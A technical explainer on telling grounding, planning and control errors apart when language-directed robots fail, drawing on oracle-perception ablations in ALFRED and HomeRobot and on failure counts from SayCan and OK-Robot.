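# Telling grounding errors from planning errors when language-directed robots fail

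## What counts as a grounding, planning or control error

A language-directed robot takes a spoken or typed instruction in ordinary words and tries to carry it out in a home, a laboratory or a simulator. In early systems, engineers had to write the robot's description of the world by hand. Pretrained vision and language models now supply much of that description, so a robot can attempt requests about objects that nobody listed in advance.

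A robot told to put a mug in the dishwasher will often fail. An observer can see that the mug is not in the dishwasher, but not why. The robot may have picked up the wrong object (a grounding error), followed a plan that could never have worked (a planning error), or fumbled the grasp (a control error). These errors need very different repairs and pose very different risks. A robot that misses its grasp usually ends up holding nothing, while one that has chosen the wrong object may carry out every later step as designed.

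The cause of a failure is easiest to find in a modular agent, a robot system with separate parts for perception, planning and control. Engineers can inspect and replace each part's output. A vision-language-action (VLA) model is instead a single trained network that turns camera images and an instruction into movements.

### One instruction, step by step

Suppose the instruction is "put the mug from the counter in the dishwasher". *TiPToP* (Shen, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a modular agent that illustrates the steps that follow. The system works on tabletops and does not open doors, but the same sequence applies to the dishwasher task.

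The robot first takes a pair of images with a stereo camera on its wrist. One branch of the software estimates the distance to each point in view, builds a cloud of 3D points, and proposes grasps (positions and angles at which the gripper could close). A second branch sends an image and the instruction to a vision-language model, a network trained on images and text together. The model returns labelled boxes around the objects and a symbolic goal, which for the mug might be In(mug_1, dishwasher).

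To write "mug_1", the model has to choose a referent, the particular object in the scene that a phrase refers to, and there may be a second mug on the table. In Shen and colleagues' example, the instruction was to serve peanut butter crackers on each tray, and the model had to distinguish two packets of them from the Goldfish and Cheez-Its nearby. The software then merges the two branches, so that every object has a shape, a location and a list of possible grasps.

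A symbolic planner then lists candidate sequences of steps (move, pick, move while holding, place), and an optimiser searches for positions and paths that make one of them physically possible. In the cracker scene, a soda can blocked every grasp on one packet, so the short sequences failed and the planner found a longer one that moved the can first. Finally, a controller drives the joints along the computed path, keeping the hand within 5 mm of it. The system takes pictures only once, before it moves, which engineers call open-loop execution.

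The parts can come in a different order. *OK-Robot* (Liu, Orru and colleagues, 2024) tested a home robot that relies on a scan of the room, which a person makes beforehand with an iPhone. A detector labels what the scan contains. The robot chooses the referent by comparing a numerical encoding of the request with the encodings stored for each small cube of space, and drives to the best match. There is always a best match, even when nothing in the room fits the request well. The robot then takes a new image, grasps the object, carries it and drops it.

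Any of these parts can make the mug task fail. The vision-language model may draw its box around the wrong mug, the one on the table, and the robot then puts that mug away without any further mistake. The planner may leave out the step of opening the door, so that the robot carries the right mug to a closed dishwasher and lets go. Or the fingers may close a moment too early and tip the mug over.

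### The two questions

To classify an error, we ask whether the robot's step was right given its belief about the scene, and whether that belief was true. "Belief" here means only what the robot's scene record holds at that moment: the labels, positions and states that its software has stored.

| What the robot does | Step right given the belief? | Belief true? | Type of error |
|---|---|---|---|
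| Puts away the table mug, recorded as the counter mug | Yes | No | Grounding |
| Releases the mug at a door it recorded as shut | No | Yes | Planning |
| Tips over the correct mug while closing the gripper | Yes | Yes | Control |

A grounding error occurs when the robot links a phrase in the instruction, or in its own plan, to the wrong object, place or state, or to nothing. Perception mistakes that cause the wrong link count as part of the error. A planning error is a choice or order of steps that would not reach the goal even if the robot's record of the scene were accurate. A control error occurs when the robot attempts the right step on the right object but carries it out badly.

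One run can contain several of these errors. If the robot picks the table mug and also forgets the door, the evaluator has to decide how to classify the failure. In *Experiences from Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation*, Zhang, Qi and Zheng (2025) gave each failed trial one main category, based on the earliest error that led to the failure (the earliest-error rule). In *SpatialMem* (2026), which describes a visual memory for finding things indoors, an episode can have several tags. Its percentages are shares of all tags, so they can't be compared directly with percentages of failed trials.

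Published labels also do not always match the three definitions. In *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* (2026), the class "grounding/semantics" covers actions that cannot have their intended effect, including those whose preconditions fail. Letting go of a mug at a closed dishwasher would belong to this class, even if the robot's picture of the scene was correct. *TrySee* (2026), a system that adds a vision module to a language-based planner, instead counts some grounding errors as planning errors. Its "planning accuracy" score rose sharply with the new module, mainly because the planner stopped attaching wrong location labels to objects, so much of the gain was in grounding. The remaining errors, such as skipping part of the task or failing to open the gripper before a grasp, were planning errors in the strict sense.

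### Three hard cases

**Wrong depth.** The robot selects the right mug, but its depth estimate puts the mug three centimetres too far away, and the gripper closes on air. Under the two questions, this is a perceptual grounding error, even though it looks like clumsiness, because the controller went exactly where the scene record sent it and the record was wrong. Fixing it would take better depth sensing, not a better controller.

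Many counts classify such a run by the step at which the failure appears. Liu and colleagues list a faulty grasp of a transparent object among the failures of their manipulation module, although a faulty point cloud caused it. Zhang and colleagues trace grasp errors mainly to drifting visual grounding and noisy depth readings, but still count them as grasp errors and keep a separate class for "perception misalignment". They also acknowledge that many of their recorded failures are hard to assign to a single root cause. The survey *Multimodal Embodied Agents* (2026) treats translating an intention into targets and coordinates as part of acting, not perceiving. That is defensible, since the robot did identify the right mug, but it means that the failures counted under "grasping" may include an unknown number caused by the robot's false beliefs.

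A reasonable rule is to count a failure as a grounding error only if the perception software's output was wrong. Otherwise, every slip on a wet handle could be classed as a false belief about friction, and no control errors would remain. Shen and colleagues attribute 13 of 55 failures to the rough 3D shapes that their software builds for objects. These shapes get the outline of a banana wrong, for instance, and lead to collisions. Such failures are grounding errors because the software produced the wrong shape. A slip on the handle is a control error if no component estimated the handle's friction.

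In a variant of this case, the instruction omits "from the counter" and the only mug is in a closed cupboard. The robot looks around the kitchen, finds no mug and stops. If its record marks the inside of the cupboard as unknown, this is a planning error, because the robot's own information showed that the plan should include looking inside. If its software treats anything unseen as absent, this is a grounding error, because the record wrongly shows that the kitchen has no mug and the phrase "the mug" is matched to nothing.

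So the classification depends on a design choice that an observer of the robot cannot see, and some designs exclude the case. Shen and colleagues require every relevant object to be at least partly visible from one camera position. The household benchmark *When Robots Do the Chores* (2026) counts an object that the robot never discovered as a memory error. In *Design and Evaluation of LLM Chaining-Based Task Planning* (2026), planning succeeded in all ten real-robot tasks, but four were not fully completed, which the paper attributes to an "execution layer" that includes object recognition. One remedy it proposes is to have the robot search another spot when it detects nothing. That would change the plan, which suggests that the planner's perfect score depended partly on where the paper drew the line between planning and execution.

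Suppose an instruction is ambiguous because two mugs stand on the counter, and the robot takes the one the speaker did not mean. If the detector registered only one mug, the record was incomplete and the error is in grounding. If the record held both and the robot took one at random, the error is in planning, because the robot should have asked which one the speaker meant. Whether failing to ask counts as an error depends on the rules of the test. *ONTOPLAN* (Nam, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner that asks follow-up questions about requests such as bringing "the book I was reading yesterday". In the paper's main comparison, against systems that cannot ask, every question received the same automatic reply telling the planner to make reasonable assumptions and continue. Under that rule, a sensible guess is correct behaviour even if the robot picks the wrong object.

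Here the published classifications differ more than in either of the other cases. Liu and colleagues attribute a request that retrieves the wrong object to navigation, because their robot consults its map to know where to drive. In *RoboAgent* (2026), a planner for simulated household tasks, "low-level control errors" may include runs where several objects of one kind are in view and the agent has no way to specify which one it is referring to. *Affordance-Aware Interactive Decision-Making and Execution for Ambiguous Instructions* (2026) classifies a misunderstood task as a planning-level error.

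### Errors, failures and hazardous events

An error is a wrong output from a component, while a failure is when the task's goal is not achieved. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction for navigation robots. A hazardous event is an event during the run that could injure a person or damage an object. Any of these three can occur without the others.

Robots commonly make errors and still complete the task, because later observations often correct the error. In *Affordance-Aware Interactive Decision-Making and Execution for Ambiguous Instructions*, perception errors occurred in 0.3 to 3.9% of valid video frames without affecting task completion. It is rarer for a robot to fail without making an error, but such cases are easy to construct. Nam and colleagues included requests that nobody could fulfil, such as fetching a skateboard from a house that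 has none. A robot that searches properly and reports that there is no skateboard has not completed the task, even though none of its parts has malfunctioned.

Hazardous events are the hardest of the three to identify from ordinary test results. The arm may knock a glass off the counter on its way to the dishwasher and still put the mug where it should go. A test that checks only the final state records a success. Nam and colleagues partly address this problem with conditions that must hold throughout a run. One of their tasks is to open all the closed doors except that of the home office. A robot that opened the office door and shut it again would violate the condition even if the final state were correct.

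A robot can also create a hazard without making an error. If it is told to set a full kettle at the very edge of a table, it can ground the instruction, plan and move correctly, and still leave scalding water within a child's reach. Many failures, meanwhile, are harmless, such as when an arm hovers over a mug until time runs out. Zhang and colleagues ended trials at a time limit or a safety stop and counted both as failures. This is a sensible way to measure success, but the resulting percentage does not distinguish robots that ran out of time from those that had to be stopped for safety.

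### Why one success rate fits many robots

The usual headline figure is the aggregate success rate, the share of all test runs in which the goal condition held at the end. Some invented numbers show how little it reveals about the parts. Let a robot ground its instruction correctly in 0.8 of runs, plan correctly in 0.9 of the runs that got past grounding, and move correctly in 0.85 of the runs that got past both. Then

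0.8 × 0.9 × 0.85 = 0.612,

or about 0.61. Each factor is a stage-conditional success: the share of runs that pass a stage among those that passed the stage before it. Other triples give the same total.

| Invented robot | Grounding | Planning | Control | Overall | Overall if grounding were perfect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.77 |
| B | 0.65 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.61 | 0.94 |
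| C | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.62 |

B goes after the wrong object, or finds none, in 35 of 100 runs. C does so in only one, and when it fails, it usually drops the right object. Their success rates are equal, so a buyer who compares only those would miss this difference.

Raw failure counts also mislead because the number of failures at one stage depends on how many runs reach it. In 1,000 runs, robot A fails 200 times at grounding, 80 at planning and 108 at control. With perfect grounding, its control failures would rise to 135 with no change to the arm, because more runs would reach the control stage. A similar shift appears in *TrySee*, where the main type of failure moved from grounding to task reasoning once the vision module was in place.

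Multiplying stage-conditional rates from a single set of runs assumes only that the stages come in a fixed order and that a failure at any of them ends the run. When the three rates come from separate tests of each part, as they often do, the multiplication also assumes that failures are independent. They may not be, since a clear glass mug is hard both to detect and to measure for depth, so two components may fail on the same runs. If separate tests gave 0.8, 0.9 and 0.85, independence would predict an overall rate of 0.61. The actual rate would be 0.80 if the failures overlapped as much as possible and 0.55 if they never overlapped. The last column of the table requires a similar assumption, that the planner and the arm would do as well on runs that used to fail at grounding as they do on the others.

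Reliability engineers call this calculation the series model. The US standards institute NIST lists its conditions in a handbook page, *How can you evaluate reliability from the "bottom-up"?*: the parts fail independently, the first failure brings down the whole system, and nobody repairs anything. Liu and colleagues' home robot comes close to meeting the last two. It has no error detection, and its steps form what they call "a simple linear chain", so the overall success rate can fall below 60% even when each module succeeds at least 80% of the time.

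The model does not hold for closed-loop robots, which check their results and try again. The robot in *Sequential Planning via Anchored Robotic Keypoints* (2026) tests conditions after its steps. When a check fails, it first tries a small correction, such as grasping again. It can also draw the arm back 10 cm, detect the objects again and repeat the same plan. It asks for a new plan only when these attempts run out. If robot A had one extra grasp attempt with the same 0.85 chance of success, its control rate would rise to 0.98 and its total to 0.70. These figures are optimistic, because whatever made the first attempt fail, such as a misread glass surface, will often affect the second.

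When a missed grasp triggers a new detection, a control failure may lead to the correction of a grounding error. Grounding has then happened twice in one run, with different results, so the run has no single value for grounding success, however accurately the retry rate is estimated.

### Ways of finding the cause

Researchers have several ways to find which component is responsible for the failures in an aggregate success rate. The most direct is to replace one component's output with correct answers from an oracle, usually the simulator's own record. When that component is perception, the test is called an oracle-perception ablation. It would distinguish the invented robots B and C, because one's success rate rises to 0.94 and the other's barely changes. Real robots have no such record, so people more often review the failed runs by hand and sort them into an error taxonomy, a fixed set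 of named causes. Experimenters can also deliberately degrade an input by a known amount and measure how quickly success falls. Counterfactual replay takes one failed run, corrects one component's output and runs the rest again to see whether the failure disappears. A VLA model may have no separate output to correct, so researchers change the instruction and keep the scene the same. If the arm reaches for the same cube whatever colour the instruction names, the colour word is not guiding it.

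## Ground-truth perception in ALFRED and HomeRobot

An oracle-perception ablation replaces the output of an agent's vision networks with the simulator's ground truth in the same format. The replacement is usually two images per camera frame, one that labels each pixel with its correct object class (segmentation) and one that gives each pixel's true distance (depth). The agent then repeats the same tasks with its mapping, planning and movement software unchanged. Any difference in success rate beyond the normal variation between runs is therefore due to perception, for that agent on those tasks.

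The oracle corrects the robot's reading of what the camera sees, but it doesn't reveal anything outside the camera's view, so a mug in a closed cupboard stays hidden. If two mugs are in view, the oracle labels both as mugs, and the agent still has to choose between them. Even with perfect perception, it can make a grounding error by choosing the wrong one.

### FILM's ablation table

ALFRED, which Shridhar and colleagues released in 2020, is a benchmark of household tasks in simulated rooms. The agent receives camera images and an instruction such as "Put a heated apple on the counter", and it has to work out that the apple must go into the microwave and come out again. To pick something up, the agent marks the object's pixels in the current image, and the simulator performs the grasp. The gripper never slips, so most remaining control errors are collisions and bad standing positions.

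*FILM* (Min, Chaplot and colleagues, 2021) presents a modular agent for this benchmark, with four parts. A language module reads the instruction once, predicts which of ALFRED's seven task types it belongs to, and fills in the names of the objects. Each type has a handwritten template. The template for "clean and place", for example, is to pick up the object, put it in the sink, turn the tap on and off, pick the object up again, and put it at its destination.

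The mapping module estimates depth and segmentation from each camera image, projects the labelled points into 3D, and flattens them into a top-down map of 5 cm squares. If the target is not yet on the map, a search module proposes a new place to look every 25 steps, based on where small objects tend to lie relative to furniture. A fixed, rule-based policy then steers the agent to the nearest mapped instance of the target and performs the action.

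An episode succeeds if the agent completes every subtask within 1,000 steps and 10 failed actions. Min and colleagues replaced the inputs one at a time and then together. They ran each test on about 820 validation episodes in rooms the networks had seen in training and about as many in new rooms.

| Ground truth supplied for | Success in familiar rooms (%) | Success in new rooms (%) |
|---|---|---|
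| Nothing | 24.63 | 20.10 |
| Segmentation | 34.02 | 29.35 |
| Depth | 26.59 | 30.73 |
| Segmentation and depth | 43.22 | 55.05 |
| Segmentation, depth and language | 47.44 | 62.48 |

Perfect perception raises the success rate in new rooms from 20% to 55%. The other 45% of runs still fail, as do 57% in familiar rooms. Perfect perception could not prevent some of these failures, because Min and colleagues did not design FILM to search inside closed cupboards and drawers, where the target is quite often located in ALFRED.

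The language oracle, which supplies the correct task type and object names, adds another 7 points in new rooms and 4 in familiar ones. A wrong task type causes a planning error by selecting the wrong template, while a wrong object name causes a grounding error by directing a sound plan at the wrong object. Min and colleagues corrected both at once, so the table doesn't show how much of the gain comes from each correction.

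### Why the order of the oracles matters

Correct depth raises FILM's success in new rooms by 10.6 points when added to the ordinary agent and by 25.7 points when added to an agent that already has correct segmentation. Both figures come from the same table.

Suppose that 40 of 100 runs succeed with the robot's own perception. Of the other 60, 10 fail only because of a wrong label, 10 only because of a wrong distance, 20 because of both, and 20 for reasons unrelated to perception. Correcting the labels first gains 10 runs, and then correcting the distances gains 30. If the distances are corrected first, they account for 10 of the gained runs and the labels for 30. The 20 runs with both errors are credited to whichever correction comes second, because they succeed only once both errors are fixed.

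The remedy is to test all four combinations, a two-by-two design, and to compute the interaction term:

interaction = success with both − success with segmentation only − success with depth only + success with neither.

In the example this is 80 − 50 − 50 + 40 = 20, the number of runs that needed both corrections. The interaction can also be negative. If either oracle alone would fix the same 20 runs, each adds 20 points on its own, but the two together also add only 20.

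For FILM, the interaction is 15.1 points in new rooms and 7.2 in familiar ones. A fair way to divide it is to average each oracle's gain over every order in which the oracles can be added. These averages, called Shapley values, add up to the total gain.

| Oracle and rooms | Gain if added first | Gain if added second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth, new rooms | 10.6 | 25.7 | 18.2 |
| Segmentation, new rooms | 9.3 | 24.3 | 16.8 |
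| Depth, familiar rooms | 2.0 | 9.2 | 5.6 |
| Segmentation, familiar rooms | 9.4 | 16.6 | 13.0 |

This changes one of the paper's conclusions. Min and colleagues called depth a bottleneck only in new rooms, because correcting it alone gained so little in familiar ones. But once the labels are correct, correcting depth adds 9 points in familiar rooms too, about as much as correcting segmentation alone. A developer who followed the paper's advice and fixed segmentation first would then find that depth had become a problem.

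There is no average gain for the language oracle because Min and colleagues tested it only after adding the other two. The table covers five of the eight possible combinations of oracles. The 7-point gain from language in new rooms is therefore for an agent with perfect vision. The gain could be much smaller for the ordinary agent, since a correct plan is little use to a robot that can't find the apple.

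Some interaction is expected because stage success rates multiply, so improving one stage helps more when the others are good. If depth and segmentation errors occurred independently in FILM's runs, the success rate with both oracles in new rooms would be 29.35 × 30.73 / 20.10, or about 45%. The actual rate was 55%, most likely because the two kinds of error tend to occur in the same runs. Small objects are a plausible cause in ALFRED, where some pencils cover fewer than 200 pixels even from very close.

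### Different agents in the same rooms

Earlier in 2021, *A Persistent Spatial Semantic Representation for High-level Natural Language Instruction Execution* (Blukis, Paxton and colleagues) tested the same four combinations on HLSM, another ALFRED agent. HLSM keeps a 3D map of 25 cm cubes. One controller chooses the next subgoal, such as picking up a CD, and a second finds the way there and acts. In *OPEx*, Shi, Sun and colleagues (2024) built an agent around GPT-4, which plans the subtasks and selects skills from a library. They replaced depth and segmentation only as a pair. The success rates below are for the validation tasks in new rooms.

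| Agent | Learned perception (%) | True depth (%) | True segmentation (%) | Both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLSM | 18.3 | 20.1 | 34.7 | 40.2 |
| FILM | 20.1 | 30.7 | 29.4 | 55.1 |
| OPEx | 35.9 | not tested | not tested | 59.4 |

HLSM and FILM start within two points of each other, but true depth adds 18 points for FILM and under 4 for HLSM, averaged over both orders. HLSM may gain less partly because its large cubes hide small errors in distance and because it discards pixels whose depth estimate is uncertain, though neither paper tests this. Whether depth is the bottleneck in ALFRED therefore depends on the agent.

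HLSM's interaction term is 3.7 points, which may be noise. Blukis and colleagues ran the unmodified agent five times and found a standard deviation of 1.1 points. If each of the four cells varies independently by that much, the interaction has a standard error of about 2.2 points. FILM's 15-point interaction would be well above that if its runs vary similarly.

Blukis and colleagues focused mainly on the gap between familiar and new rooms. HLSM did 11.3 points better in familiar rooms with learned perception, but only 0.5 points better with both oracles. They concluded that perception was the main obstacle to working in new rooms. FILM's figures complicate this, because with perfect perception it did almost 12 points better in the new rooms than in the familiar ones. The validation set has only four new rooms, against 88 familiar ones, and those four may be easier for FILM for reasons unrelated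 to vision. So the size of the gap depends partly on which rooms the benchmark's designers held out.

Individual runs show which errors ground-truth perception could have fixed. In one run, HLSM's vision mistook a reflection on an alarm clock for an obstacle, and the agent recorded its path to the goal as blocked. With ground-truth depth, that run would probably have succeeded. In another, the first controller specified a CD when the task called for an egg, and the segmentation network then labelled a vase as a CD. Ground-truth segmentation would have corrected the label, but the agent would still have been looking for a CD instead of an egg.

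OPEx also tests improved but still imperfect perception. Stronger depth and segmentation networks raised success from 35.9% to 40.8%, about a fifth of the way to the oracle's 59.4%. An oracle can correctly label a pencil from across the room, where a camera image may not contain enough detail for any network to do so. The oracle's gain is therefore a generous estimate of what better vision networks could achieve. Comparing only learned and oracle perception also doesn't show how success changes between the two, which experimenters can measure by adding errors in graded amounts.

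OPEx leads FILM by almost 16 points with learned perception but by only about 4 with perfect perception, so much of its lead seems to come from coping with bad perception. This may simply be because Shi and colleagues allowed OPEx more failed actions per episode than FILM, since extra attempts help most when perception is unreliable. They also gave OPEx a second map that labels objects by majority vote over several views, but this does not explain the lead, because success was slightly higher without it (36.2%).

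Removing the planner and leaving the rest of the agent to plan as it went reduced success from 35.9 to 30.6%. This loss of 5 points doesn't show that planning matters less than perception, even though perfect perception added 23.5 points. The loss measures how much the existing planner contributes, whereas the gain measures how much perception errors reduce success.

A test on ALFWorld, a text version of the same kind of household task, is more informative about planning. ALFWorld describes the scene in words and carries out actions on command, so vision and movement can't fail. OPEx solved 73% of 134 games, and 84% after people gave it basic facts about the environment, such as that the agent can hold only one object at a time. The episodes differ from those in the earlier test, so the two sets of percentages can't be subtracted, but the ALFWorld results show that the agent made many mistakes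 that better vision couldn't have prevented.

### A ceiling below 100%

Some failures that remain under perfect perception and language may come from tasks that even a faultless agent could not complete, rather than from errors in search or movement.

Pchelintsev, Patratskiy and colleagues (2025) came close to testing this in *LERa*, a study of replanning, the revision of a plan after a step fails. To keep other errors out of the results, they built an oracle agent with correct plans and near-perfect knowledge of the environment. It completed every task in two other simulators as long as nobody altered the scene, but about 75% of tasks in ALFRED.

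They attribute 15 to 20 points of the shortfall to ALFRED's plan templates, which don't account for objects hidden in containers. If a task needs a knife in one of several drawers, the agent may go to an empty drawer. About 5 more points were due to bugs in the simulator, which sometimes failed to put an object down for no apparent reason or displayed an object without the pixel mask that an agent needs to select it.

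Only the bugs set a true limit, since an agent could find the knife by opening the drawers one after another. The plans were "correct" in that they matched the benchmark's templates, but omitting a necessary search is a planning error. FILM has the same weakness, so its 62% success rate with every oracle in place is probably closer to its best possible result than its 38% failure rate suggests. It is hard to say how much closer, because Pchelintsev and colleagues first filtered out repetitive episodes and their agent could teleport.

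Scores on ALFRED have risen since these ablations, but they remain well below that mark in the published comparisons. On the test tasks in new rooms, FILM scored 24.5% in 2021, and OPEx, with the stronger vision networks, scored 41.3% in 2024. Shi and colleagues left several other high-scoring leaderboard entries out of their comparison because they could find no description or code for them. Researchers have also used ALFRED to build other tests. Pchelintsev and colleagues took 251 ALFRED episodes and made a second version of each in which an object's state was different, for instance a microwave that was already open. Their replanning module raised the oracle agent's success across both versions from 32% to 54% in new rooms.

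### HomeRobot's four stages

ALFRED's headline success rate is the share of tasks an agent completes in full. The HomeRobot benchmark (Yenamandra, Khanna and colleagues, 2023) also records how far the robot got in each run. Every instruction has the form "Move (object) from the (start receptacle) to the (goal receptacle)", where a receptacle is a piece of furniture with a surface, such as a table or sofa. The simulated homes have several rooms, and the test objects include categories absent from training.

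The agent has to find the object, pick it up, find the goal receptacle and place the object on it. By the paper's definitions, each stage after the first can count as a success only if the previous one did, so dividing a stage's success rate by the previous stage's rate gives its stage-conditional success.

One of the two agents in the paper has a separate policy for each skill, trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a program for successful attempts. The policies receive depth and a segmentation mask rather than the colour image itself. The mask comes either from the simulator or from Detic, a detector that can look for any object class named in words, so the comparison changes the mask but not the depth reading.

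*HomeRobot Open Vocabulary Mobile Manipulation Challenge 2023 Participant Report* (Kuzma, Humennyy and Partsey, 2024) gives figures for this agent that it credits to the HomeRobot paper, but a later version of that paper has different figures. The table shows both sets as percentages of all runs, with stage-conditional success in brackets.

| Figures and mask | Object found | Picked up | Receptacle found | Placed (overall success) |
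|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuzma and colleagues, ground truth | 55.7 | 50.2 (90.1) | 35.2 (70.1) | 11.6 (33.0) |
| Kuzma and colleagues, Detic | 19.8 | 11.8 (59.6) | 6.3 (53.4) | 0.8 (12.7) |
| Later version, ground truth | 66.6 | 61.1 (91.7) | 50.9 (83.3) | 14.8 (29.1) |
| Later version, Detic | 21.7 | 10.2 (47.0) | 6.2 (60.8) | 0.4 (6.5) |

Perfect masks raise overall success by 10.8 points in the first set and 14.4 points in the second. These absolute gains are a better guide than the relative ones, about 14-fold and 37-fold, which are unstable because success without perfect masks is very low. In both sets, the agent with perfect masks still fails in more than 85% of runs.

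The first set of figures implies that, out of 1,000 runs with perfect masks, 443 end before the agent finds the object, 55 at the pick, 150 on the way to the receptacle and 236 at placement. Finding the object ends the most runs, but placement has the highest failure rate, since two-thirds of the 352 runs that reach it fail. In the later version, placement is the weakest stage by both measures, ending 361 runs against 334 for finding the object.

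The high rate for picking is partly due to the simulation, because the object snaps to the gripper if it is in view and the end of the arm comes within 0.8 m. Yenamandra and colleagues also tried a stricter rule that required the arm to move to the object. A simple grasping routine that started from a good viewpoint reached the object 79% of the time, but only 47% of the time without a collision. On a physical robot, the learned agent found the object in 14 of 20 trials and picked it up in nine. If the simulator modeled grasping realistically, more of the failures that remain under perfect perception would be control errors.

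Placement has much stricter rules. The object must stay almost motionless on the receptacle for 50 consecutive steps, and the robot must not collide with anything while placing it. Kuzma and colleagues examined 32 runs that failed at this stage. In eight, the object did not come to rest, and in seven it missed the receptacle. In five, the arm blocked the camera, and in three, the robot misdetected the receptacle. In another five, the receptacle had no annotation in the simulator, a benchmark fault like ALFRED's missing masks. The remaining four either never started the placing skill or had no clear cause. Better object labels would fix only a few of these failures.

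### Agents trained on perfect masks

The drop in performance from ground-truth masks to Detic's masks may exaggerate the harm done by the detector's errors. Yenamandra and colleagues trained the policies only on ground-truth masks, so the test was their first exposure to flawed ones. Kuzma and colleagues noticed that Detic's mask for an object could vanish from one frame to the next, which never happens with ground truth. The agent then behaved unpredictably and sometimes got lost. A policy trained with flickering masks might have learned to continue despite them.

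The measured drop therefore reflects both the detector's errors and the policy's lack of training on them. The benchmark's other agent, which uses motion planning and handwritten rules, offers some evidence that the second factor contributes. Its performance fell less when the masks got worse, and with Detic it was better than the learned agent at finding objects. Yenamandra and colleagues attribute this to its map, which combines predictions over time. Separating the two factors would require another two-by-two design, with policies trained on true or detected masks and tested on each. HLSM has the same problem to some degree, because Blukis and colleagues trained its controllers on maps built from true depth and segmentation.

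Kuzma and colleagues improved the detector instead. They trained a second detector on 50,000 images from the simulated homes and merged its masks with Detic's. Overall success rose from 0.8% to 4.0%, about 30% of the way to the ground-truth figure. Retraining the placing policy with a new reward raised it to 5.2%. Their agent also repeated the first two skills until a pick succeeded, so the improved masks may not account for all of the rise to 4.0%.

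Their results also show a weakness of stage-conditional rates. With the merged masks, the agent reached the receptacle in 77% of the runs in which it had picked up the object, compared with 70% for the original agent with ground-truth masks. The two rates describe different sets of runs, because the agent picked up the object in only 33% of runs with the merged masks, against 50% with ground truth. The runs that passed this stage with the merged masks may have been in smaller or simpler homes, where the receptacle was also easier to find, which could explain why imperfect masks had the higher rate.

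*Towards Open-World Mobile Manipulation in Homes* (Yenamandra, Yadav et al., 2024) reports the results of a 2023 competition on the HomeRobot benchmark. Of the 61 teams that entered, only seven beat the benchmark's original agents. The winner, UniTeam, completed 10.8% of the simulated test episodes, the runner-up 3.2%, and the better of the original agents 0.8%. The organisers concluded that perception was still the main bottleneck.

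UniTeam, however, used Detic, the same detector as the original agents. Its 10.8% came close to the 11.6% that the learned agent achieved with perfect masks, although on different episodes. According to the organisers, the best entries were better at noticing and recovering from errors, and at combining perception with decisions. The original agents attempted each skill once and moved on even if it failed. The oracle swap therefore correctly showed that detector errors were causing most runs to fail, but it could not show that a better detector was the only solution, because a robot that checks its work and looks again can recover much of the same loss.

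## Where failed runs broke down in SayCan, OK-Robot and later systems

Physical robots have no simulator record, so evaluators usually watch the failed runs or read their logs, then count how many failed at each stage. The counts depend on how the evaluators group the stages and where in the run they check for errors.

### SayCan's kitchen trials

Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, published an early count of this kind for SayCan, a system in which a large language model chooses the steps for a wheeled robot with one arm. The robot had a library of short skills with text labels, such as "find a sponge" or "pick up the apple". At every step, each skill received two scores. The language model supplied the probability that the skill was a sensible next step for the instruction. A second network, trained by reinforcement learning, estimated from the current situation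 how likely the skill was to succeed. This second number is the affordance score. SayCan multiplied the two:

score = P(useful next step, given the instruction and the steps so far) × P(skill succeeds, given the current state).

The robot ran the highest-scoring skill and repeated the process until "done" scored highest. Suppose someone has spilled a drink and no sponge is in view. To use invented numbers, the language model might give "pick up the sponge" 0.6 and "find a sponge" 0.3, while the affordance scores are 0.1 and 0.9. Multiplying the scores gives 0.06 and 0.27, so the robot looks for a sponge first.

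Ahn and colleagues tested 101 instructions in a mock kitchen, where the robot had learned its skills, and in a real office kitchen. Three raters judged whether the chosen skills could achieve the instruction, regardless of what the arm did, and three judged whether the robot had done the task. A majority decided each question. In the mock kitchen, 84% of the plans were valid and 74% of the tasks succeeded. In the real kitchen, the figures were 81% and 60%.

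The paper attributes 65% of "the errors" to the language model and 35% to the affordance scores. The passage is about planning, so the split most likely applies to the runs with invalid plans. This gives roughly the following results per 100 runs.

| Result | Mock kitchen | Real kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid plan, language model at fault | 10 | 12 |
| Invalid plan, affordance score at fault | 6 | 7 |
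| Valid plan, failed execution | 10 | 21 |
| Success | 74 | 60 |

The table assumes that no run succeeded after an invalid plan and that the 65/35 split holds in both kitchens. The second assumption is only approximately true, because the mock kitchen had 16 invalid plans and no whole-number division of 16 gives 65% and 35%. The published split therefore probably pools several sets of runs.

The main cause of the mock kitchen's 26 failures depends on how affordance failures are grouped. The paper counts them as planning failures, which gives 16 planning failures and 10 execution failures. But the affordance score estimates what the robot can physically do, so these failures could just as well be grouped with execution, which would then have 16 failures to the language model's 10. If all three categories are listed separately, the language model and execution cause about the same number of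 failures. In the real kitchen, execution is the largest cause under each of these groupings.

Most affordance failures count as grounding errors, because the network got the current state wrong. One family of instructions tested whether the system could recognize the current state when the task was partly done. To plan "Put the coke on the counter", for example, it had to detect whether the robot was already holding the can. Only 64% of the plans for this family were valid, and the failures generally came from wrong affordance scores.

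However, the count of six grounding errors out of 26 failures is probably too low. The skills were networks working from camera images, so they could make grounding errors too, but if one picked up the wrong can, the run counted as an execution failure. The language model also had trouble with requests such as "bring me a snack that isn't an apple". Choosing the apple would be a grounding error, but the count would attribute it to the language model.

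The count is also a poor measure of how much each component contributes. Without the affordance scores, the share of valid plans in the mock kitchen fell from 84% to 67%. In every 100 runs, the affordance network was at fault in about six but prevented about 17 other planning failures. The count depends on the choice of tasks too. When Ahn and colleagues added skills for opening and closing drawers and tried 21 requests, every plan was valid but only a third of the tasks succeeded. With more drawer tasks in the test, the arm would have looked like the main problem.

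### OK-Robot in ten homes

Liu and colleagues give a finer breakdown for OK-Robot, their home robot that looks objects up in a scan of the room. The robot drives to the object and takes a new picture. One model then proposes grasps for everything in view, and another keeps only those on the named object. The robot succeeded in 58.5% of 171 trials with everyday objects in ten New York homes.

Manipulation failures ended about 25% of the trials and navigation failures 15%. The most common specific cause, however, was retrieving the wrong object from memory, at 9.3% of trials, followed by difficult grasp poses at 8.0% and hardware problems at 7.5%. These last three figures also include later trials in tidier rooms, but manipulation caused more failures than navigation there too. Memory retrieval ranks first because it accounts for most of the navigation failures, while the manipulation failures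 are spread over many causes.

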